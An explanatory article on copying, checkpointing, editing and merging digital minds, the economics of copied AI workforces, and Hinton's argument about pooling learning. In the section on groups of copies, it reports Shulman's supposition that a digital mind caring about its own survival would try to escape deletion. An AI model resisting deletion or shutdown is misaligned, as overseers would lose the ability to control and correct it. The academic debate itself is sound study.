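# Copying, backing up and self-modifying digital minds, and how fast their capabilities spread

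## What it means to copy, back up and edit a mind

A digital mind is a mind, or a system doing a mind's work, that runs as software, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers the language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, as well as emulations (or uploads), hypothetical digital minds that engineers would make by scanning a human brain and running a model of it. Anyone who has a digital mind as a file can copy it exactly, save a version to return to later, and edit it. Nobody can do any of this with a person. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1990s about how much faster new abilities would spread because digital minds can be copied, saved and edited.

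Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compared raising a person with copying a digital mind. A person needs nine months of gestation and then close to two or three decades before they can do productive work, and Sotala put the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at 216,000 to 252,000 dollars. A digital mind can be copied very quickly, at no cost beyond access to the hardware that runs it. The philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, described this kind of reproduction as "rapid, cheap, and potentially industrial". These savings in time and money apply only after someone has trained the first mind, which for a leading model takes a great deal of data, computing and time.

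### Weights and running copies

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers in its neural network that hold what it learned in training. The developer starts with weights that encode nothing useful, has the network predict the next token in a huge body of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models released by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, processed 15.1 trillion tokens in its first training stage. Running the trained model to produce output, called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

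On disk, a model is a long list of numbers, called weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion weights and fills 758 GB, or two bytes per weight. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than seven times as many, but its file is only about twice as large because Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits each. Rounding a finished model to fewer bits changes it slightly, so the rounded version is not an exact copy. Moonshot avoided this by doing the later stages of training with the rounding already in place. Any of these files can be copied exactly, and engineers can check a copy by comparing checksums, short codes that change if a single byte differs.

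A copy, or instance, is one running process that uses a given set of weights for its own conversation or task. Besides the weights, it has a context, which is the text the model can read, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. It may also keep notes in outside files and use tools such as a search engine or a command line. An example in Moonshot's instructions for programmers shows how much an instance depends on its context. A user asks the K3 model for three random numbers. K3 lists five in its reasoning, which the user does not see, and then gives three. The user next asks for the other two. K3 can answer only if the programmer's software sends the earlier reasoning back with the new question, because the first exchange did not change the weights.

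The data a model keeps for a running conversation is small compared with its weights. LMSYS, a group that develops open software for running models, gives figures in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* for a layout that splits K3 over eight processors. On each processor, a conversation takes about 54 MB of fixed-size state, plus about 27 KB for every token of context. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, that comes to about 2.8 GB, while the processor's share of the weights is close to 195 GB. One set of loaded weights can also serve many conversations at once. Starting another copy on a machine that already runs the model therefore takes only the memory and processor time for one more context, without copying the weights again.

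Copies with identical weights soon behave differently because each has a different context and operators usually run models with some randomness in the choice of each token. Even without that randomness, the same calculation can give results that differ in the last digits on two sets of processors, as LMSYS's engineers found.

### What a checkpoint saves and leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that can be loaded again later, so it serves as a backup of the model. Developers routinely save many checkpoints during training, because each stage starts from the one the previous stage produced. The K2-Horizon team published 380 checkpoints across its six models, each with a tag that lets anyone load the model as it was at that point in training.

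Restoring the checkpoint brings back the model's general knowledge and skill, but not a running copy's conversation, notes, tools or permissions to use them. To back up a running copy in full, its operator must also save the text of its context and its outside files. That text is usually enough to rebuild the copy's internal state, since the model can process it again, but software can also save the state directly. Part of K3's working memory overwrites itself at every token and cannot be run backwards, so LMSYS's program takes snapshots at intervals. When a new request begins the same way as an earlier one and then differs, the program restores the nearest snapshot and replays the few tokens between it and the point where the requests diverge. This allows one conversation to branch into several with the same beginning.

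A saved emulation would hold both long-term skills and the state of the moment, because a brain has no clean boundary between them. Sotala, drawing on earlier work by Shulman, describes an employer who saves an emulated worker while it is rested and motivated, then deletes the running copy when it tires and starts again from the snapshot. The restored worker would lack whatever the tired one had learned since the save, so this would suit only jobs where the day's experience matters little. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a case where such memory loss is useful, in which a digital inspector with full access to a private computer reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of everything else. This would be simple to arrange for a language model, because those memories would be in its context and notes, outside the weights.

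Storing a backup of a model is much cheaper than keeping the model available for use. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available for use grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. As an exception, it has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and programmers can request access.

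### How long copying takes

The time to copy a file over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s) copies them in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. The Kimi K3 weights that Moonshot published on Hugging Face take up 1.56 TB, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Engineers at the chipmaker AMD also put the size at about 1.56 TB. Copying the Kimi K3 weights at 1 Gbit/s, a speed that some households can buy, takes about three and a half hours.

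| What is copied | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 758 GB | 1 h 41 min | 10 min |
| One trillion weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min |
| Human emulation, lowest estimate | 625 TB | 58 days | 6 days |
| Human emulation, highest estimate | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ TB | about 350 billion years | about 35 billion years |

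These times assume that the link runs at full speed throughout, which seldom happens in practice. They also exclude the time needed to load the weights onto processors. The cost of running a copy is separate and larger.

A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimates that storing one human brain would take anywhere from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, depending on how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites these figures to show how uncertain the requirements are. Copying a person would take days on a fast link near the bottom of that range, and would be impossible with anything like present equipment near the top. The common claim that a digital mind can be copied in minutes or hours is therefore true of trained networks of today's size, but it applies to emulations only if they need relatively little biological detail.

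Fast copying also puts the original's owner at risk. Bostrom and Shulman point out that much of a state's wealth might one day lie in the knowledge its digital minds embody, and that someone could steal it in a single act of digital piracy.

### Editing, and self-modification

The lightest way to edit a digital mind is to change its instructions or tools, which alters what a copy does without changing its weights. A developer can also attach an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside the original weights. A layer that originally computes Wx, where W is a table of weights and x is the layer's input, then computes Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are two much thinner tables. If W is a square table 7,168 numbers wide, the width of K3's attention layers, it holds about 51 million numbers. At the size LMSYS used, A and B together hold about 459,000, less than one per cent as many.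 In LMSYS's test, a 12-hour training run on 64 processors changed only the adapter, not the 1.56 TB of original weights, and raised K3's score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 13 correct to 23, with answers capped at a fixed length.

Deeper edits change the weights themselves. The K2-Horizon team trained five versions of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. It then combined their weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained, but the training before and after it took about 13 days, including a final round to repair gaps that showed up in the merged model.

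People planned and ran all of these edits. In self-modification, a system changes its own instructions, tools, code or weights, or designs its successor. Sotala held that a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible, and he expected this to be easier for an AI deliberately built to be readable than for an emulation of a poorly understood brain. Trained networks fall somewhere between the two. Their developers write the architecture and know it completely, but training sets the billions of weights, and it is hard to tell what a given weight contributes.

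A mind that doesn't fully understand its own workings can still improve itself by using copying and backups together. It makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alters each one differently, tests them all and deletes those in which the change did harm or had no effect. Sotala adds that some changes could cause problems that show up only in the long run, so the tests would have to be intensive and last a long time. Each round would therefore take at least as long as the tests, however fast the copying.

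### Bostrom's and Sotala's lists of advantages

The best-known list of the advantages software offers a mind is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reproduces it in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. It includes five software advantages, along with five hardware advantages such as speed and storage.

- Editability: it is easier to experiment with parameters in software than in living tissue. This applies to both kinds of digital mind. Bostrom's own example is an emulation to which researchers add neurons in one area of the cortex.
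- Duplicability: software yields as many faithful copies as the hardware can hold, where a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing that its parents learned. This too applies to both, subject to the size of an emulation.
- Goal coordination: a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with a common goal avoids the quarrels of a human organisation. It could apply to both, but Sotala warns that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now.
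- Memory sharing: a billion copies could synchronise their data periodically, so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour. It needs a common format for memories, and for that reason Bostrom rules it out for the first emulations. Copies of one trained network do share a format, and developers can, for instance, average the changes that separate copies have learned.
- New modules, modalities and algorithms: a digital mind could have dedicated machinery for engineering or programming, as people have for sight. Developers of trained networks already add parts of this sort, such as the 401-million-weight component through which Kimi K3 takes in images. For emulations it would depend on knowing where in the brain to attach them.

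Sotala had sorted much the same material two years earlier under four headings. Hardware advantages are greater speed, parallel processing and memory. Self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules and adjustable motivations. Co-operative advantages include copying, communication and the transfer of skills. Human handicaps are the biases that people bring to a task and a digital mind might lack. The first three headings apply to both emulations and designed AIs, to differing degrees. The fourth separates them, because an emulation would inherit human biases and have to edit them out, whereas Sotala thought a designed AI might never have them. He was writing before developers trained networks on enormous quantities of human text, from which the networks can pick up human biases.

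In Sotala's analysis, copying a digital mind requires only enough hardware, since a technician can duplicate a file without knowing how it works. Nearly all the other advantages he lists require minds that are easy to modify. If trained networks stay hard to understand, copying will become practical well before the other advantages do.

### Three senses of "spread"

The claim that digital minds would spread abilities quickly could mean any of three things: an update reaches the copies already running, a capability reaches other developers, or firms and households start using a capability and work differently as a result.

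How soon an update reaches running copies depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights there, and its customers get the new version whether they want it or not. Researchers who need stable results dislike this. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which used models to simulate survey respondents, notes that hosted versions can drift, while researchers can keep a fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely. Downloaded copies don't update automatically, so someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July keeps running that version until they choose to download another.

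A capability can reach other organisations on the day its developer publishes the weights. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace on 27 July 2026, the day of its release. Legal terms can limit this spread. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy and modify the model, but a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. The seven companies may not be able to build a model like K3 themselves, and a developer who wants the same ability in its own model still has to train it in. If the original developer keeps its weights private, rivals have no copy of the model to run or modify.

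Use in the economy can lag behind both. A hospital might be able to buy a suitable model from any of seven suppliers, with every fix installed within the hour, and still spend two years deciding whether to let it read scans.

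## The view that copying turns one trained mind into a workforce

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what copying emulations would do to a labour market. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of these but the same legal skill. The lawyer may well agree if the copy can expect to earn enough for a life it would think worth living. The copy can even borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage for contract law has dropped to about the least that any one such lawyer will accept.

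A few emulations who think this way are enough to put many of the previous contract lawyers out of work, even though the total number of contract lawyers goes up. A large share of the new ones are copies of a single person. Where no emulation knows a trade yet, lenders can finance copies to learn it. Hanson expected some delay, since people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, and the first emulations would have mostly human colleagues and no ordinary bodies. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. He also expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares in other kinds of capital could grow richer while wages fell.

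In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of an emulation's hardware and utilities, once engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", a clan being all the copies of one original person. "Spurs", copies that begin with the working day and end or retire by its close, would do most of the work. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learned on the job would go unused. He estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, because factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment. He bases this estimate on how long factories now take to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates.

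Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the argument to digital minds in general, not only those made from brain scans. Manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for it, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. As natural resources become the limiting factor, wages could fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little to support a person or an older digital mind. An owner can delete an older mind and immediately replace it with a fully capable one of the newest edition. Shulman and Bostrom, who are writing about ethics, regard this turnover as a possible wrong to the minds concerned.

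Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar growth estimate in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and he argues that copying people could make it double every year or every month. He adds that digital people could copy themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of solving a problem or gaining a skill, then keep the most successful version and copy it many times.

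### What an hour of a copy's work costs

If an hour of a copy's work sells for w dollars and its hardware and electricity cost h dollars an hour, running one more copy is profitable as long as w is greater than h. Each new copy competes with the earlier ones, so w falls as the number of copies rises. Where many sellers can make copies, w stops falling near h. If the emulations can refuse work, w stops somewhat higher, at the lowest pay they will accept.

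Somebody also has to pay for training the first mind. If training costs F dollars and N copies each work H hours before a better model replaces them, the full cost of an hour is

cost per hour = F/(NH) + h

The figures in the following table are invented. Training costs $1 billion, each copy works 8,000 hours in one year, and hardware costs $2 an hour.

| Copies running | Training cost per hour | With hardware |
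|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125,000 | $125,002 |
| 1,000 | $125 | $127 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 cents | about $2.13 |

No employer would spend $1 billion to train one person, because over a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year, the training would add $12,500 to the cost of every hour worked. If a million copies of a digital mind run for a year, the same spending adds less than 15 cents an hour. If customers pay $50 an hour, each copy earns $384,000 a year above its hardware cost, so about 2,600 copies repay the training within the year. If a better model makes the copies obsolete after six months, the training cost per hour doubles.

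Competition drives the price towards $2, but a developer who sells at $2 never recovers the billion dollars spent on training. With a million copies working, the developer needs to charge only 12.5 cents more, but can do so only if rivals can't sell the same mind without having paid for the training. Hanson noted this problem in 1994 and compared trained emulations with software, which sells well above the cost of one more copy. He suggested that some families of copies would decide centrally how many of themselves to make, to keep the price up. Wages therefore fall to hardware cost only where the trained mind is free to copy, or where several developers have trained equally good minds and undercut one another.

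More training is worth doing when many copies benefit from it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of processors, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. They treat output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is the computing used to run copies and T is the computing used for training. Training with ten times as much computing cuts the computing needed to run copies, for the same output, by a factor of 10ᶜ. Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though this is very uncertain.

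If c is 1, doubling I, the compute used to run copies, doubles output because twice as many copies are working. If T, the training compute, also doubles, each copy becomes twice as productive, so twice the hardware yields four times the output. Human workforces don't gain in this way, because teaching one person doesn't teach the others. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the result assumes twice as many copies produce twice as much and sell it at the same price. They also note that developers can usually trade training compute against running compute only over a few factors of ten.

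### Firms that copy whole teams

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument from workers to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its best-known engineers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't easily write down, and firms now pass it on slowly, by having people work together. Patel expects firms to copy teams as well as individuals, so a small group that has proved it works well could take on a thousand projects at once. Hanson wrote of the same idea in 1994, describing "team families" of emulations.

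Patel thinks copying would change management more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed change to the code and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. Patel also imagines the copies merging what they learn, which is a separate claim. The cost of filling any role would become the cost of the computing it uses, so the expensive roles would be those where more thinking keeps improving the results. He suggests that running the AI chief executive itself might be worth $100 billion a year to Google.

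Patel draws on the essayist Gwern Branwen to explain why the best companies don't already take over every market. A successful corporation can't reproduce itself the way a successful organism does, because nobody can duplicate its people or its culture. A firm made of software could reproduce itself. It could also grow larger, because in Ronald Coase's theory firms exist to avoid the cost of dealing through the market, and exact copies would deal with one another at very low cost. Patel still expects markets to survive, since a firm's internal plans need the outside test of profit and loss. With labour so easy to copy, rival firms would be protected mainly by intellectual property, such as the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software. He acknowledges that all this is speculative, and says he is 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

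Tacit knowledge is the weakest part of the scenario. A faithful emulation of an engineer would have her tacit knowledge from the start, because it would be copied from her brain. But Patel explicitly excludes emulations and assumes descendants of language models that can do nearly anything a person can. These models would have to acquire an engineer's judgement from written records or from experience on the job, and copying could spread that judgement only after one model had acquired it.

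### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Hanson's spurs and Karnofsky's temporary copies both depend on copies that are willing to stop. Shulman (2010) builds an evolutionary argument on that willingness in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, and its employer would lose the savings from deletion.

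One of these savings comes from running only fresh copies of a rested worker, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy would first study the material. The employer would then save a snapshot of that copy and set duplicates to work on the separate parts. He expected more from experiments in education, because their gains accumulate. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Deletion would also keep the group loyal. Its members could test one saved version exhaustively, then delete every copy before experience could change its values.

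These advantages matter so much because the wage has already fallen to the cost of hardware. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hardware rents for $2 an hour and an ordinary emulation produces $2 worth of work in that time. A lineage that produces 10 per cent more can bid the rent up to $2.20, and the others can then no longer pay for the hardware they need to exist. A superorganism could also keep its price up by limiting how many copies it makes of itself, without help from patent law. Shulman extends the argument to countries. If economies were doubling every few weeks, a state that banned such groups could fall far behind one that allowed them, so states with bans would feel pressure to drop them.

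Some people might agree to live this way. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives may see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

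Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that copies would often be short-lived but thought that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains. Farmers, for example, have long worked under threat of starvation without sharing their neighbours' values. An emulation could agree to its terms before anyone creates it, including that its life ends when it can no longer pay for hardware. Such a market would favour emulations who accept these terms peacefully, a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group.

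Hanson also saw drawbacks in relying on identical copies. Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge afterwards, so a group that keeps returning to a single saved version loses those adaptations. The version that is best on average may be worse at every task than the copy that specialises in it. He observed that, in nature and in business, values align closely within one brain or team but much less across a species or nation. He expected one trained emulation to supply all the workers for some range of tasks and granted that those copies would co-operate a little more easily, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

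Hanson's comparison with nature and business is the closest either side comes to evidence, but it draws on minds that nobody could copy with their values intact, and such copying is the new element in Shulman's argument. Hanson's alternative also has a weakness, because it needs courts strong enough to enforce a contract that ends in deletion. Much of the dispute doesn't apply to language models, since their operators already start a copy for one task and end it afterwards without needing its consent. Hanson's point about sameness still applies fully to these models.

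### Whether copies think alike

A thousand people bring different knowledge to a problem because each has learned a small and unusual portion of what there is to learn. Copies of one network have all learned the same things, so they may miss the same solution and make the same mistake, in which case the extra copies add little.

Statistics gives a measure of the loss. Suppose that copies all estimate the same quantity, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the estimates of N copies is then only as good as averaging those of

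N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent workers of the same quality. With r at 0.1, an invented and fairly low value, 100 copies are worth about nine independent workers. A million copies are worth ten.

The formula applies only when the copies work on the same question. If a million clients each need a contract, a million similar lawyers can write them, and it doesn't matter to the clients that the lawyers think alike. Hanson's 1994 essay made roughly the same distinction. He expected a large family of copies to be at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity, and to do well in trades such as contract law, where a standard worker can build a reputation that every copy shares. Research, which most forecasts of explosive growth rely on, is closer to the creative trades.

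Defenders of the workforce view reply that copies need not stay alike, and Hanson thought they would diverge on purpose. He claims that identical twins raised together differ more than those raised apart, and he expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. A network trained on the writing of many people may also be able to think in several ways when instructed to. These replies are plausible, but a copy with new instructions still has the same weights, and a blind spot in them may persist whatever the instructions.

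Training copies separately would make them differ more deeply, and the cost equation suggests that it would be affordable. Giving 100 versions of the hypothetical $1 billion model a further $10 million of training each would raise the total bill to $2 billion. Spread over a million copies working 8,000 hours each, that adds another 12.5 cents per hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers to want trainees who turn out very differently, so that the best are very good, and then workers who perform as uniformly as possible. The K2-Horizon team's five specialists show that developers can already train versions of one large model separately. However, the five share a starting point, and neither Hanson nor Patel measures how much separate training reduces shared mistakes. The similarity objection therefore limits what a million copies can add to a single hard problem, by an amount that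 nobody in this debate has measured, but it barely affects work that divides into separate jobs.

### Tasks that copies cannot do

Growth economists have a different objection, which would hold even if every copy were original. Output depends on many tasks that need one another, so a limitless supply of workers for some of them leaves the rest to set the pace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". In their simplest example, total output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of the separate tasks:

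Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ...).

With ten tasks and 100 units of each, Y is 10. If copies supply an infinite amount of one task, Y rises to 11.1, a gain of 11 per cent. If they supply infinite amounts of nine, Y rises to 100, and running more copies doesn't raise it further until somebody automates the tenth task.

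Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this type to American data. They found that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the private business sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If automation continues at its general historical pace, the model projects annual growth of only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, the model projects explosive growth, but not until about 2060, when the last weak links are automated.

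Both dates are provisional. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they estimated which tasks firms automated each year by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Jones (2026) gives a plainer example of a weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's summary of that essay, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that Jones fully accepts that AI abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

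Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the Jones and Tonetti model is specific to AI. He proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, alongside human labour and ordinary capital in each task. He also proposes letting inventors target bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. The first change would speed up growth wherever digital workers can do the scarce task, but where they can't, only the second would help.

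The fullest answer from growth economics is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless more of the task is done or it becomes infinitely valuable. He gives energy production as a likely example. If people alone did such a task while computers expanded everything else, its value would rise until it was worth automating, however much computing that took. All bottlenecks are therefore eventually automated, and from then on output grows at the same rate as computing. Some work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it.

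In Restrepo's model, wages cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills. Hanson reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Restrepo nevertheless expects human pay to be higher on average than before, even as labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Hanson, and Shulman and Bostrom, think that pay could drop below what a person needs to live. One difference is that Restrepo lets computing grow without limit, along with energy where physical work requires it, while in Shulman and Bostrom's account natural resources become scarce as the number of copies rises.

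Restrepo's conclusion depends on his first premise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that premise by supposing that at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, so human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing. If computing has a ceiling, a task that is merely very expensive to automate can have the same effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last bottleneck could instead be the human effort of verifying what automated workers have done. This matters especially for a copied workforce, because every copy adds work to check. Restrepo and his critics do not contradict one another, since he describes what happens after the last essential task is automated without saying when that will be. Jones and Tonetti describe how long it could take.

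Research on AI itself may avoid some of these limits, because it needs fewer kinds of work than a whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this case. It treats every reduction in the compute needed to run a model as population growth, since the same hardware can then run more automated researchers. Without such reductions, their number stays fixed in the model, and a fixed population cannot keep growth exponential. Even with them, growth slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because those tasks make up a growing share of the real cost of research and eventually determine its pace.

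Karnofsky has a narrower answer to the bottleneck objection. He grants that digital people would be poor substitutes in jobs that need a human body or a meeting in person, but argues that they could still do everything needed to make more computers and so more of themselves. They could do the research entirely on computers, and he thinks that robots under their direction could in principle run the mines and factories and build the solar panels. The number of copies could then grow quickly without any human work, even if human hairdressers stayed scarce. If a chip factory still needed human technicians for one essential step, the number of copies could grow only as fast as the factory could train technicians or find a way to do without them.

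## The view that copies can pool what they learn

Copying a mind spreads only what it knew at the time. What a copy learns later stays with that copy unless the others have some way to get it. Pooling means combining what separate copies have learned so that each copy has all of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, argues that digital minds, unlike people, can pool what they learn, and that this lets them acquire far more knowledge than any person.

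### Hinton's argument

Hinton's talk abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* contrasts mortal and immortal computation. A brain's computation is mortal because what it has learned is stored in connections that work only with its own neurons, so the knowledge is lost when the brain dies. A younger brain can get some of that knowledge before then by mimicking the older one, but Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Digital computers use more energy and need precise manufacture, but the same network can run on many machines, and anyone who has saved the weights can run it again after the original hardware is gone. Thousands of identical copies can therefore each study a different dataset and average the resulting changes to their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

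Hinton often measures the difference in bits. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. In an extract from another podcast, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their changes. Two people talking at 10 bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to exchange that much. The ratio is only rough. Hinton told Bartlett that digital minds share information billions of times better than people, but he wrote "millions of times" in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

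Bostrom's billion copies would exchange stored data when they synchronise every hour. He refers to databases and data files in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces. If each copy wrote 1,000 tokens of notes an hour, together they would write a trillion tokens an hour. In about 15 hours, they would produce as much text as the largest K2-Horizon model processed in its first training stage. No copy could read a trillion tokens an hour, so the copies would have to search the shared notes when they needed something, or a developer would have to train the contents into the weights.

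### Averaging changes during training

Copies pool most completely while they are still in training. After a network processes a batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight that shows how the network's error would change if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With N copies, the rule is

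w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + ... + g_N) / N

where w is the list of weights, gᵢ is the gradient that copy i computed from its own batch, and η sets the size of the step. All the copies begin with the same w, exchange their gradients and apply the same average, so they are identical again afterwards. If the batches are equal in size, the result matches what one machine would get by working through every batch before changing anything.

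To explain learning to Bartlett, Hinton gave the example of raising a connection's strength from 2.4 to 2.5. Suppose one copy would raise that connection by 0.3 based on its data, and another would lower it by 0.1. The average change is +0.1, so both copies move from 2.4 to 2.5. Hinton calls this procedure "very democratic", but weighting every copy equally has a drawback. If only one copy in 1,000 encounters something new and important, averaging shrinks its change to a thousandth of its original size.

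To pool what they learn by sharing gradients, copies must have the same architecture, the same weights at every step, and very fast links between them. At two bytes per weight, the gradient for a trillion weights is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10 Gbit/s link. Because a training run has many thousands of steps, developers normally put the processors close together and connect them with much faster links.

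### Averaging copies that trained apart

Copies can also train separately for days and combine their weights once at the end. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define model merging as combining the weights of several networks into one without further training. In the simplest version, each copy starts from weights θ₀ and ends at weights θᵢ. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, called a task vector, records what its training changed. The merged model is

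θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + ... + τ_N)

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. Setting λ to 1/N gives the plain average of the copies. Researchers call the general method task arithmetic.

Merging can fail completely even when both networks work perfectly. For example, suppose two small networks each have two hidden units and return whatever number they receive, f(x) = x. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative (an operation called relu), and multiplies that by an output weight. One unit computes relu(x), which handles positive numbers, and the other computes −relu(−x), which handles negative ones. The two networks store these units in opposite order.

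| Network | Unit 1: input and output weight | Unit 2: input and output weight | Result for x = 3 | Result for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network returns zero for every input because the two networks' weights cancel. Averaging their answers would have worked, since both are right. The order of the units makes no difference to what either network does, and nothing in training favours one order over another. Even a layer of ten units has 3.6 million possible orders. Hinton told Bartlett that seeing the strengths of all the connections in someone else's brain would do him no good, because his own neurons work and connect differently. Two digital networks that began training from different random weights have much the same problem, so copies need a common history as well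 as digital hardware before their weights can be usefully averaged.

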